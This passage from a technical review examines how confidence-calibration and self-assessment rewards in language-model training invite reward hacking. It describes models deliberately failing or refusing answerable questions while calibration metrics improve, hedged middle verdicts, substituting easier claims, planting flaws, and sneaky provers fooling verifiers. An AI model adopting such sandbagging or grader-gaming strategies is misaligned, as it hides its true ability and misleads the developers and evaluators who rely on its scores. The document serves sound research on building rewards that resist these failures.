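where f′ and g′ are the rates at which the payments change and 0⁺ means a confidence just above zero. If h(c) is always negative, the reward also passes the strict version.

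The equation sets the ratio between the rates at which the two rewards change with stated confidence. At c = 0.8, a small increase in confidence must lower the reward for a wrong answer by four times as much as it raises the reward for a right one. A model that is right four times out of five then gains nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. The sign of h(c) ensures that higher confidence raises the reward for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones.

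The inequality prevents deliberate failure by requiring that a right answer earn at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. Checking the lowest confidence is enough because, once the exchange rate holds, the slope of the honest reward at p is f(p) − g(p). Since f rises and g falls, this gap is smallest at the lowest confidence, so if it is nonnegative there, it is nonnegative everywhere.

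With a squared penalty of weight k, a right answer at confidence 0 earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward passes the test only if k ≤ 1. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest weight that passes. With k = 2, a right answer at confidence 0 earns −1. A logarithmic penalty fails the test at any weight, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches 0.

Tan and colleagues also describe the safe rewards in terms of quizzes, which makes the result easier to see. Each quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for skipping, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so a model should expect to gain from entering only if its chance of being right exceeds t. RLCR's reward equals the total score from such quizzes over all values of t, with more weight on those with low t. A model that states confidence c enters every quiz with t below c. An honest model never expects to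 lose points in a quiz it enters, and a model that states 0 enters none. The doubled penalty is equivalent to doubling the score from every quiz and then subtracting 1 point for each right answer.

In principle, a model can fail on purpose only part of the time. If its chance of being right is c and some lower probability p would earn more reward, it can try its best on a fraction p/c of its attempts, write gibberish on the rest, and truthfully state a confidence of p. It can also fail only on the questions where failing increases its reward. Tan and colleagues warn that such selective failure might go unnoticed if overall accuracy rose during training.

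### What the models learned to do

Most of the experiments used Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small model with about 3 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues trained it separately on four sets of questions:

- BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain short-answer mathematics. Tan and colleagues split BigMath by how often another small model had solved each problem, and DeepMath by a difficulty rating.
- HotpotQA supplies ten text sources, two of which are relevant.
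- HotpotQA-Modified leaves out two of the ten sources. Easy questions keep both relevant sources, medium questions lose one, and hard questions lose both, so the model has to answer the hard ones from memory.

Tan and colleagues trained each model for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight answers per question. Their variant of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division can't explain the results. They tested each trained model with 16 answers per question.

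Accuracy came out as follows, where "single penalty" is RLCR's reward and the logarithmic penalty has a weight of 1:

| Test questions | Correctness only | Single penalty | Doubled penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.939 |
| BigMath, medium | 0.755 | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.698 |
| BigMath, hard | 0.323 | 0.312 | 0.319 | 0.275 |
| DeepMath-103K, easy | 0.531 | 0.511 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
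| DeepMath-103K, medium | 0.394 | 0.380 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepMath-103K, hard | 0.419 | 0.398 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 0.627 | 0.632 | 0.530 | 0.202 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 0.425 | 0.418 | 0.232 | 0.062 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.096 | 0.020 |
| HotpotQA | 0.657 | 0.650 | 0.651 | 0.647 |

The doubled penalty eliminated the model's correct answers on DeepMath. On HotpotQA-Modified, compared with training on correctness alone, the model lost 16 percent of its correct answers on easy questions, 45 percent on medium ones and 54 percent on hard ones. The single penalty caused almost no loss at any difficulty level. When Tan and colleagues removed the reward for correctness and kept only a confidence penalty, accuracy fell to about zero on all four datasets.

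Tan and colleagues illustrate the model's failure with its answers to three questions from the last training step on HotpotQA-Modified with the doubled penalty. The model answered one question in all eight attempts, with a confidence of 60 or 70 on a scale of 0 to 100. On another, it gave up all eight times, with answers such as "Unknown" and "Not provided" at confidence 0. On the third, it gave up six times and guessed "Hog" twice, at confidences of 60 and 70.

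"Hog" was apparently wrong. The two guesses in that group scored about −0.72 and −0.97 and the six refusals scored 0, for an average of −0.21. Each refusal was therefore 0.21 above average, so training made refusals more likely. Once all eight answers to a question are refusals, training on that question can't make the model stop refusing unless it happens to guess again.

A developer might well have missed that the model was giving up on hard questions. Its overall accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified was 27.9 percent before reinforcement learning and 28.6 percent after training with the doubled penalty. Accuracy rose from 44 to 53 percent on easy questions and fell from 12 to 10 percent on hard ones. Calibration looked excellent, with an error of 0.04 compared with 0.06 under the single penalty. The model also became better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, since a refusal at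 confidence 0 counts as a wrong answer correctly identified. The usual measures of self-judgment therefore improve when a model gives up, and a developer can detect the loss only by comparing accuracy on hard questions with what the model could have reached.

Two other small models behaved similarly on HotpotQA-Modified. For these, Tan and colleagues had a separate language model judge whether each answer was a refusal. On hard questions, Qwen 3 4B refused 6 percent of the time when trained on correctness alone and 53 percent of the time when trained with the doubled penalty. For Gemma 4 E2B, the rates were 0.3 and 67 percent.

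Some of those refusals may be what a user would want. The hard questions were missing both of their relevant sources, so "not enough information" is a reasonable reply. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should refuse such questions or guess with low confidence. For developers who prefer refusals to guesses, they show how to build a reward that favors giving up only when the model's confidence is below a chosen level. But DeepMath's problems were complete and had answers, so missing information doesn't justify the collapse there.

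### Hackable rewards that nobody hacked

The doubled penalty did no visible harm on BigMath or plain HotpotQA, although the theory implies that it should have. Qwen 2.5 3B solves only about a third of the hard BigMath problems, so giving up would have earned more reward on many of them, but its accuracy there barely changed.

The model's average accuracy on each dataset fits the results better than the theory's question-by-question prediction. Trained on correctness alone, the model reached about 67 percent on BigMath and 66 percent on HotpotQA, but only 42 percent on DeepMath and on HotpotQA-Modified. Under the doubled penalty, failing on purpose earns more reward than trying when accuracy is below 50 percent, and the model learned to fail on the two datasets where its average was below that threshold. The threshold for the logarithmic penalty is about 65 percent, and the damage was mild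 on BigMath, where the average was just above it. Qwen 3 4B, which is better at mathematics, reached about 70 percent or more on DeepMath in its better runs, and it didn't learn to fail there under either penalty.

One possible explanation is that the model first learns a general tendency to try or to give up, and becomes selective only when there is a clear sign that a question is hopeless, such as a missing source. This is a guess, and Gemma 4 E2B is an exception to the pattern. On HotpotQA-Modified it answered 42 percent correctly with the logarithmic penalty, no worse than when rewarded for correctness alone, but it did learn to give up under the doubled penalty. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work.

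They did find a way to make the logarithmic penalty harmless. Their models state confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which the reward formula converts to a value no lower than 1/202. With a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, the logarithmic penalty passes the test everywhere above 1/203, so the model can't state a confidence low enough to gain reward by answering wrongly. Accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. The same approach works for any unbounded penalty if the developer restricts the range of confidences and makes the weight small enough.

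### When honest effort earns almost nothing

RLCR passes the test, and the experiments so far support it. A different group found that it can still cost a model half its right answers. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, trained models to answer factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. They compared a reward for correctness with RLCR's single penalty and with a reward of their own, which keeps the payments for right and wrong answers in separate bands. The table gives the percentage of right answers on Natural Questions (NQ), which they used in training, and on SimpleQA-verified, which they didn't:

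| Model | Test | Correctness only | Single penalty | Separate bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQ | 43.1 | 22.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SimpleQA-verified | 34.8 | 21.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NQ | 61.1 | 65.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleQA-verified | 40.7 | 24.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | NQ | 45.7 | 28.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA-verified | 42.2 | 33.1 | 41.8 |

Xuan and colleagues regard the drop under the single penalty as reward hacking. They don't describe the lost answers, but the other measures closely resemble those of Tan and colleagues' hacked models. On NQ, the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.09, and the model became very good at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

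This is consistent with the theorem, which compares deliberate failure with an honest attempt by a model that already states its confidence correctly. Most models start out overconfident. If a model is right with probability p but states confidence q, its average reward under RLCR is q(2p − q), which is negative whenever q is more than twice p. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter search model got 34 percent of the NQ questions right and stated an average confidence of about 0.9 on a set of questions it got wrong. At those values, its average reward is about −0.2 per question. It could gain 0.2 by failing deliberately, or about 0.31 by keeping its answers and lowering its confidence to 0.34. Lowering its confidence is better, but both changes raise the reward, and training can move the model toward either.

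After the model has given up, the reward for trying again is tiny. If the model has a 10 percent chance of being right, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.01, which a slight overstatement of confidence or a small length penalty could cancel. Xuan and colleagues point to the same weakness when they observe that RLCR's lowest reward for a right answer and its highest reward for a wrong one are both 0.

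Tan and colleagues found evidence that a small margin matters even in a reward that passes their strict test. One of their rewards gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so an honest model earns about p²/2 when p is small, half of what it earns under RLCR. On DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 3B reached only 26 percent with this reward, compared with 42 percent when rewarded for correctness alone. They suggest that a heavy penalty on overconfidence favors low-confidence answers early in training, which are less often right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from. With the single penalty, Qwen 3 4B also refused 25 percent of the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions, four times as many as with correctness alone.

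Still, a model that starts out overconfident doesn't always collapse. Qwen 2.5 3B started HotpotQA-Modified training with an average confidence of about 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.28, and the single penalty did not harm it. The two groups used different tasks and somewhat different training methods, and no experiment shows which difference mattered.

### Two ways to widen the margin

Xuan and colleagues' own reward, the margin-separated calibration reward, pays

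> right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
>
> wrong answer: −β₂q²

with β₁ and β₂ positive. A right answer earns at least 1 even at confidence 0, and a wrong answer earns at most 0, so the two bands never touch. With both weights at 1, this is RLCR's reward plus an extra 1 for every right answer. An honest attempt with a 10 percent chance then earns 0.11 instead of 0.01. The overconfident search model that lost 0.2 per question under RLCR would gain about 0.14, so it would no longer profit from giving up.

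Tan and colleagues' theorem requires the two weights, β₁ and β₂, to be equal. Otherwise, the model earns the most by misstating its confidence. For example, if β₂ is twice β₁, a model with an even chance of being right earns the most by stating a confidence of one third.

As the table shows, separate bands kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training or raised it. A simpler change, cutting RLCR's penalty to a third, did nearly as well in most cases, with 44.5 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model on NQ. Both changes appear to weaken calibration compared with the single penalty. That model's calibration error on NQ was 0.30 with either change, against 0.09 with the single penalty and 0.53 with correctness alone. Part of the difference is misleading, however, because a question the model gives up on, by answering wrongly at confidence 0, counts as perfectly calibrated.

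The other repair penalizes a model for failing questions it used to solve. Before training, a developer has a frozen copy of the model attempt each question several times and records the share of attempts that succeed as the reference accuracy, r. During training, each wrong answer incurs an extra penalty of m × r. This penalty doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still has the same incentive to report its confidence honestly. The penalty distinguishes a model that can't answer from one that has stopped trying, and admitting failure still carries no penalty on questions the model has never solved.

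The doubled penalty protects least where the incentive to fail deliberately is strongest. Under it, an honest attempt scores p(2p − 1 + mr) more than deliberate failure. If the model's ability hasn't changed since the reference run, so that r = p, an honest attempt scores higher only when p is above one third for m = 1, or above one quarter for m = 2. A flat extra penalty of 1 on every wrong answer would work for all questions, because it makes the two rewards at confidence 0 equal again.

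Reference accuracy also doesn't measure what a model could still learn. Qwen 2.5 3B solved 16 percent of the DeepMath problems before reinforcement learning and 42 percent after training on correctness. A penalty based on the 16 percent would have done little to protect the improvement beyond that. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Xuan and colleagues tried this kind of penalty, so only the arithmetic supports it.

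### From right answers to proof scores

Tan and colleagues list partial credit and noisy grading, both unavoidable with proofs, among the limits of their work. They dropped yes/no questions from DeepMath partly because such questions would need a proof to show real understanding, and automatic grading of proofs can be unreliable.

Their test at the lowest confidence applies directly to a proof generator's reward, which passes if a good proof with a self-score of 0 earns at least as much as a bad proof with the same self-score. With DeepSeekMath-V2's weights of 0.76 and 0.24, the good proof earns far more, as long as the critiques are equally good. Dividing 0.24 by 0.76 gives a penalty of about 0.32 per unit of proof score, which is well below the limit of 1 and close to the reduced penalty that preserved accuracy in Xuan and colleagues' experiments.

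Partial credit makes a milder form of sabotage possible. Suppose a developer doubled the penalty, so that the reward was the proof score minus twice the gap between proof score and self-score. Suppose also that a generator has a proof that is equally likely to score 1 or 0.5. Its expected reward is 0.25 whichever of the two scores it predicts. If it deletes a routine step so that the verifier is sure to give 0.5, and predicts 0.5, it earns 0.5, which is twice as much. With a penalty weight of 0.32, the intact proof earns about 0.67 on average, so deleting the step would lower the reward.

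A verifier's errors can also make deliberate failure the better choice. Suppose 60 percent of a generator's proofs of some theorem are correct, but the verifier rejects one correct proof in five and accepts no wrong ones. The proofs then pass 48 percent of the time. Under a doubled squared penalty, with only pass and fail as outcomes, the generator does better by failing on purpose, even though most of its proofs are correct. A reward that passes Tan and colleagues' test prevents this, provided that honest proofs pass at least as often as deliberately wrong ones. Rejections still lower the expected reward for an honest attempt, but not below the reward for failing on purpose.

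The theory also assumes that all wrong answers given with the same confidence earn the same reward. A meta-verifier's scores can break that assumption, so DeepSeekMath-V2's reward can still favor planted flaws even though its weights pass the test.

A fault in Tan and colleagues' training runs suggests that some check on the critique is still useful. In several runs on HotpotQA-Modified, the stated confidence settled at about 10 on a scale of 0 to 100 and stayed there for hundreds of steps, while accuracy kept improving. The model's written analysis often expressed high confidence in the same answers, so the model was probably using a scale of 0 to 10. Tan and colleagues repeated those runs, and they recommend checking that the written analysis supports the stated number.

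## Empty answers and other work made easy to judge

The models in the previous section gave up because a penalty for misplaced confidence could outweigh the reward for being right. A model can also gain by giving up simply because an empty answer is easier to judge than a plausible mistake. Two papers from March 2026 describe models collapsing this way, one in code and the other in short-answer mathematics, but neither worked with full proofs.

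### The empty solution loop

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to judge them, a method they call V1-PairRL. The model writes four solutions to each programming problem, and each solution earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The model then reads its solutions two at a time and gives each a score from 1 to 10, which is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The judging reward for each score is 1 minus its distance from the test result, and the two rewards are averaged over the pair. A score more than 0.2 away from the test result earns nothing, a rule meant to discourage middle scores (see the next section).

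Unlike a proof generator, this model has to match real test results, so it can't get reward from a verifier's mistakes. It can still get reward by writing programs that obviously fail.

Suppose both programs in a pair are wrong but look reasonable, and the model recognizes each as wrong 60 percent of the time and otherwise gives it full marks. Its average judging reward is 0.6. If both programs are empty, it gives them the lowest score and earns a reward of 1. As the model's code gets worse, judging gets easier, so the judging reward rises although the model has not become a better judge. Singh and colleagues call this the empty solution loop.

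They fix this by training the model's judging only on pairs that contain at least one correct solution. A pair of empty programs then earns no reward. The model can still easily give an empty program a lower score than a correct one, but it must first write the correct one.

The rule has two drawbacks. If the model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, a set of four attempts includes a success only 34 percent of the time, so about two thirds of these sets give no practice in judging. The model also never sees a pair in which both programs are wrong, so it may learn to assume that one of them is right. That would be a problem for a proof generator, which often has to conclude that none of its proofs work.

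There is little evidence for the loop itself. Singh and colleagues write that the generator "may collapse" into empty or trivially wrong programs, but they show no training curve of this collapse and no comparison run without the pairing rule. They do show that training with the rule works. The finished model's solve rate on CodeContests was 8.7 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only to write code, and almost 3 points higher on two versions of another coding benchmark.

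It is also unclear how strongly the judging reward would affect the code. In the training objective the paper describes, programs get credit only for passing tests, and verdicts only for accuracy. An empty program never gets the judging reward directly, so that reward could affect the code only through the weights that writing and judging share. When all four programs for a problem fail, their test results are identical, so training has nothing to counteract a drift toward empty programs. In DeepSeekMath-V2 the link is direct, because a single reward covers both the proof and its self-assessment.

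A developer could adapt the pairing rule to proofs by giving the self-assessment reward only in groups where at least one proof scores 1. Training would then reinforce neither admitting failure nor claiming success when all 16 proofs fail, but honest admissions of failure would still earn the reward when at least one proof succeeds. The drawback is that the generator would get no training in admitting failure on the problems it can't solve at all, where an honest admission is most useful.

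### Training confidence by itself

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, had models state their confidence before answering. The target is the success rate of the whole group of answers to that question, and the penalty is the squared distance from that target. If a quarter of the answers are right, the target is 0.25.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in two stages, rewarding only correctness in the first and only confidence in the second. Each stage made one pass through the mathematics data. During the second stage, the confidence reward rose and the responses became much shorter. Li and colleagues plot the fall in length and call it a sharp collapse, but they don't say how many words or tokens were lost.

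They also print two of the degenerate answers, both to routine questions that included all the necessary information. The first question was to find x given that the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) are parallel. The correct answer is −2, but the model's output was a request for more context, with a stated confidence of 0.003. The second was to find the value of a fraction built from the sine and cosine of an angle, given the angle's tangent. The model's output was a complaint that the instruction was unclear, with a stated confidence of 0.005.

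The incentive is the same as for the deliberate failures in the previous section. Suppose a model solves half its problems 80 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent of the time, but can't tell which are which. If it tries to solve them all, it does best by stating 0.5 each time, for an average penalty of 0.09. If it refuses every problem and states 0, its penalty is 0.

Training can reach this point gradually. Every response in a group has the same target, so only the stated confidence affects the reward. With a target of 0.25, a response that opens with a confidence of 0.003 loses 0.06, and one that opens with 0.9 loses 0.42. If the reward applies to the whole response, training reinforces both the low number and the text after it, and a refusal naturally follows a confidence near zero. Each new refusal lowers the group's success rate, which makes a low confidence more accurate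 the next time.

The solution that Li and colleagues adopted is to train correctness and confidence at the same time. They also split the credit by segment, so that the confidence reward affects only the stated confidence and the correctness reward affects only the answer. They compared this with a joint reward that applies the sum of both to the whole response:

| Test questions | Accuracy, segment-wise | Accuracy, joint | Calibration error, segment-wise | Calibration error, joint |
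|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.9% | 52.8% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Code | 77.5% | 77.4% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Factual questions | 29.0% | 29.2% | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Neither version collapsed, so keeping the correctness reward seems to have been enough to prevent the refusals. Splitting the credit mainly helped on code and factual questions, which were not part of the training. On code, the joint model's confidence scored 0.52 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, while the segment-wise model's scored 0.74. The joint model's lead in mathematics is mostly noise, since 2.5 of the 2.9 points come from a single 30-problem contest on which it solved four problems and the segment-wise model solved one.

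Splitting the credit could matter more for a proof generator. In an earlier example with 16 failed proofs, one contained a planted flaw and received an advantage of +3.87 because its critique accurately reported the flaw. With segment-wise credit, only the critique would get that advantage. The proof would get none because all 16 proofs scored 0, so training would no longer directly reinforce planting flaws. This may not protect completely against degenerate strategies, since Singh and colleagues already credited programs and verdicts separately and still considered the empty solution loop a danger.

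### Proving an easier statement

Shao and colleagues trained their generator on a fixed set of contest problems, so it couldn't choose easier ones. It could still make its work easier to judge by attempting only some of the problems, proving an easier statement than the one asked for, or writing in a style that the verifier scores consistently. Small models have learned to give up selectively in question answering, as the previous section described. Nobody has reported this with full proofs, so it remains a prediction there.

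There is evidence from real mathematics that models answer easier questions than the ones they are given. Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, Aletheia offered solutions to 212 of them, and mathematicians were able to grade 200. They found 137 wrong and 63 correct under some reading of the problem, but only 13 of those 63 were correct under the intended reading.

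In a passage quoted by InfoQ (2026), Feng and colleagues write that the model tends to misread ambiguous questions in the way that is "easiest to answer", and they connect this to reward hacking.

Some of this may be a selection effect rather than a preference for easy readings. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose the easy reading of a problem or the intended one. If it solves the easy version in 40 percent of attempts and the intended version in 10 percent, four in five of its correct solutions will answer the easy version. That is close to the proportion among Aletheia's solutions. But reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so it could train the model to choose the easy reading more often.

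Proving an easier reading of a problem can still help to prove the intended one. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI system called Aristotle proved one version of a vaguely worded problem. People on the problem's web forum then worked out which version Erdős had probably meant, and GPT-5.2 Pro extended the argument to cover it.

A proof generator can earn a much higher reward by substituting a different claim than by failing deliberately. Suppose it proves the earlier toy claim, x + 1/x ≥ 2, only for positive whole numbers. At x = 1 the left side equals 2, and for any larger whole number, x alone is at least 2. This is a flawless proof of a different claim. If the verifier misses the change, the generator can give itself a 1 and earn the full reward of 1.00 under DeepSeekMath-V2's formula, compared with 0.24 for a deliberate failure.

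Replacing the original claim with a different one earns the generator more reward on average when the verifier is more likely to miss the substitution than the generator is to prove the original. For example, if the generator solves one problem in ten, the verifier misses one substitution in five, and the generator always claims success, its average reward is 0.20 with substitution and 0.10 with honest attempts.

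None of these systems is known to have trained with a self-assessment reward, so the Erdős results show the tendency but not that such a reward strengthens it. Contest problems probably leave less room for it, since their writers try to word them unambiguously. A developer could also have the verifier write down exactly what the proof establishes and compare that with the problem before checking any steps.

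### Writing for the grader

Proof style affects scores, partly by design. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) instructed the models that wrote its proofs to explain every step carefully, because the judge would assume that they could not explain anything they left out. A model that writes longer proofs in response is following the instructions.

Other preferences are mistakes. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) studied model graders that score proofs from 0 to 7. Without supporting material such as a reference solution, a grader overscored weak proofs (those worth 0 to 2 points) by an average of 1.7 points. In 16 of the 20 largest disagreements, the proof had sophisticated presentation but fundamental logical errors.

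The same paper found that its grader also erred in the other direction, sometimes giving nearly zero to a correct proof because the model had started with a wrong approach and abandoned it. Scores on geometry proofs were especially unstable because these proofs often depend on long chains of steps, and the grader might ignore a missing step or penalize it too heavily.

Rewarding a generator for predicting the scores of its own proofs would encourage it to avoid anything that makes those scores erratic. It might delete its false starts, which would usually improve the proof. It might also replace classical geometry with coordinate calculations, or force every argument into a standard template, if the verifier scored those more consistently. These are predictions, since no published experiment compares the style of proofs written with and without a self-assessment reward.

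Such an experiment would need a control run, because the ordinary reward for good proofs also favors longer ones. Suppose the verifier gives a sound but terse proof a 1 on 70 percent of its readings and a 0.5 on the rest. With a self-score of 1 and a clean critique, the generator earns 0.85 on average under DeepSeekMath-V2's formula. If it spells out every step and always gets a 1, it earns 1.00. The proof score accounts for about 0.11 of the 0.15 gain, and the self-assessment for only 0.04. Most of any drift toward longer proofs would therefore happen even without the self-assessment reward.

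### Models that set their own problems

If a proof generator could choose what to prove, it could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, predict a score of 1 and collect the full reward every time. Some training methods let a model invent problems for itself or a partner, but the drift researchers have measured in those problems is toward needless complexity.

The difference comes from the reward. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common choice, which gives the inventor of a problem 1 minus the solver's success rate, as long as the solver succeeds sometimes but not always. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses a cruder version that gives nothing if all the solver's answers agree or if none do, so a trivial problem gets no reward under either scheme.

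Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tried a reward of this kind on theorems written in Lean. One model, the conjecturer, had to invent simpler statements related to theorems that another model, the solver, couldn't yet prove. Over a long run, the share of the conjecturer's statements with conclusions joined by "or" rose to more than 80 percent, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the original theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the original length. A statement of the form "A or B or C" is true if any part of it is, so a solver may have to search through many clauses for an easy one, which makes the problem hard but not instructive.

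Their remedy is a guide, a third model that scores each invented problem for relevance to the unsolved theorem and simplicity of wording. With the guide, the statements stayed close to the originals in length and form. The solver had fewer solvable problems to practice on, but its projected final success rate on the original theorems was 67.1 percent, compared with 65.5 percent without the guide. Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, and this gain is only slightly larger. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, approach the same problem mathematically and propose choosing new theorems that keep the training set diverse.

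Rewarding agreement raises the risk of trivial outputs. *Sci-CoE* (2026) considers a verifier that writes its own checks for scientific answers and earns reward when the answers pass. Such a verifier can settle on checks that almost anything passes, such as whether the answer has the right format. This argument is theoretical and concerns verifiers. Proof generators that choose their own theorems and earn reward for agreement will probably drift toward trivial theorems too, but that is a prediction.

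### When easy checking is the goal

Mathematicians want proofs that they can check. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) points out that websites of open problems already hold dozens of AI-written proofs, many probably correct, and that no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them. It argues that AI should produce solutions that the mathematical community can both understand and verify. A reward that leads a generator to write more clearly would help.

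OpenAI researchers tried to train for clarity directly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, worked on grade-school mathematics with known answers, building on a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. They wanted two properties:

- Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from a prover that is trying to fool it.

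To approach both, they trained a small verifier and a much larger prover in alternation. The prover is rewarded for correct and convincing solutions in its helpful role, and for wrong and convincing ones in its sneaky role. The next verifier learns from the output of both roles.

The effect carried over to people. As training progressed, contractors with 45 seconds per solution became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover for correctness alone, its solutions grew longer, solved the same question in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. However, that prover got more answers right, about 80 percent against 60 percent according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. The accuracy lost by training for legibility is called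 the legibility tax.

A prover rewarded only for convincing a verifier a thousandth of its size, measured by training compute, could learn to earn high scores while getting fewer than 20 percent of its answers right. Verifiers of that size resisted such provers only after four rounds of training against sneaky solutions.

The relative sizes of the prover and verifier also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller still. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust and the solutions stayed hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator starts each round as a copy of its verifier, so it may have trouble learning to write clearly from the verifier's scores.

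Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by using separate models for the two jobs. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The translator loses reward if it changes the solver's answer, or if that answer is wrong and the translator makes the solution look more convincing than average. The second penalty teaches it to leave mistakes visible. On another set of grade-school problems, the pair got 56.9 percent right, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0 percent), while a model trained in the older way got 22.3 percent. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the older method might have done better if its prover had been allowed to reason before writing. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

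This separation suggests a test for whether a proof generator has learned to write clearly or has only learned to avoid difficult work. It needs a control model that had the same training without the self-assessment reward, and two measurements:

- **Good proofs.** Experts grade both models' proofs against the problems as stated, with hard problems counted separately. The trained generator should produce at least as many good proofs as the control.
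- **Rewritten proofs.** The trained generator rewrites the control's proofs, sound and unsound, without changing the arguments. Judges who had no part in the training should then be better at telling which are sound.

Clearer writing passes both tests. Deliberate failure and easier statements reduce the number of good proofs, while misleading polish makes judges accept more of the unsound rewrites. The rate at which the generator's self-scores match the verifier's can rise in all of these cases, so it can't serve as the test. The helpful prover of Kirchner and colleagues became easier to judge but gave fewer correct answers. Kim and Lee's translator kept the correct answers, but its benefit to human readers hasn't been measured yet.

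## Hedged verdicts: the safe middle score

A generator can also collect self-assessment reward without changing its proof, by choosing the least risky verdict. A self-score of 0.5 is never more than half a point from the verifier's score, so it always earns at least half of the agreement reward. The evidence that this strategy increases reward for full proofs is a calculation, while the reported cases come from code and open-ended questions.

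### The best report is the median

DeepSeekMath-V2's formula gives a reward of 1 − |self-score − proof score| for agreement. When the proof score is uncertain, raising the self-score slightly helps if the proof score is higher and hurts otherwise, so it increases the expected reward as long as more than half of the probability lies above the self-score. The best self-score is therefore the median of the generator's probability distribution over proof scores, the point with no more than half of the probability on either side. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) lists this as the general result for absolute error. For squared error, the best report is the mean.

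The median can be an unlikely score. Take a generator that gives its proof a 40 percent chance of scoring 0, a 20 percent chance of 0.5 and a 40 percent chance of 1:

| Self-score | Proof scores 0 (chance 0.4) | Proof scores 0.5 (chance 0.2) | Proof scores 1 (chance 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The generator earns the most by predicting the score it considers least likely.

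In general, the middle score beats an extreme score in expected reward by 0.5 minus the probability of that extreme. Hedging is the best choice when each extreme has a probability below 0.5. The gain over the better extreme is at most half the probability of the middle score, which is 0.1 in this example. DeepSeekMath-V2 gives this term a weight of 0.24, so the gain is at most 0.024 of the total reward.

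A hedged verdict also needs a critique. If the critique names no flaw, its meta-score of 0.5 cuts the hedge's average to 0.3, below the 0.5 for reporting no flaws and claiming success. The generator needs an average meta-score above 0.83 to beat that 0.5, and it might get one by complaining about skipped routine steps.

A generator that honestly reports the most likely score loses reward under this formula. Gneiting shows how badly such a mismatch can distort a comparison by simulating three forecasters of a volatile asset price. One knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean, and another always reported the same very low number. The constant forecast had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. An additional forecaster, who also knew the process but reported the median, had an error of 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a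 single number should disclose the scoring function or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or the median. DeepSeekMath-V2 prompts the generator for a mark according to the rubric, but the generator maximizes its expected reward by reporting the median.

### With pass or fail, hedging gains nothing

The calculation changes if the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1. If a program passes its tests with probability p, a score of s earns (1 − p) + s(2p − 1) on average. This is linear in s, so no score in between earns more on average than the better of 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 always earns 0.5, while a score of 1 earns p on average and a score of 0 earns 1 − p.

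Singh and colleagues report a puzzling failure. Their model writes programs and then judges them, and the tests give only pass or fail. They write that under a plain distance reward, the model learned to give every solution a middle score such as 0.5. They call this the safe bet collapse and explain that a middle score minimizes the risk of being "very wrong." It does reduce that risk, but training increases the average reward, and always answering 0.5 earns no more on average than guessing 0 or 1 at random. Their explanation would work for a squared penalty. If a program were equally likely to pass or fail, answering 0.5 would then earn 0.75 on average, while answering 0 or 1 would earn 0.5.

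The evidence for the collapse is thin. Singh and colleagues show no training curve for it. Their appendix reports that, in a version that judges one solution at a time, the model's ability to write solutions collapsed without their fix. Middle verdicts don't obviously explain that, because programs earn reward only for passing tests.

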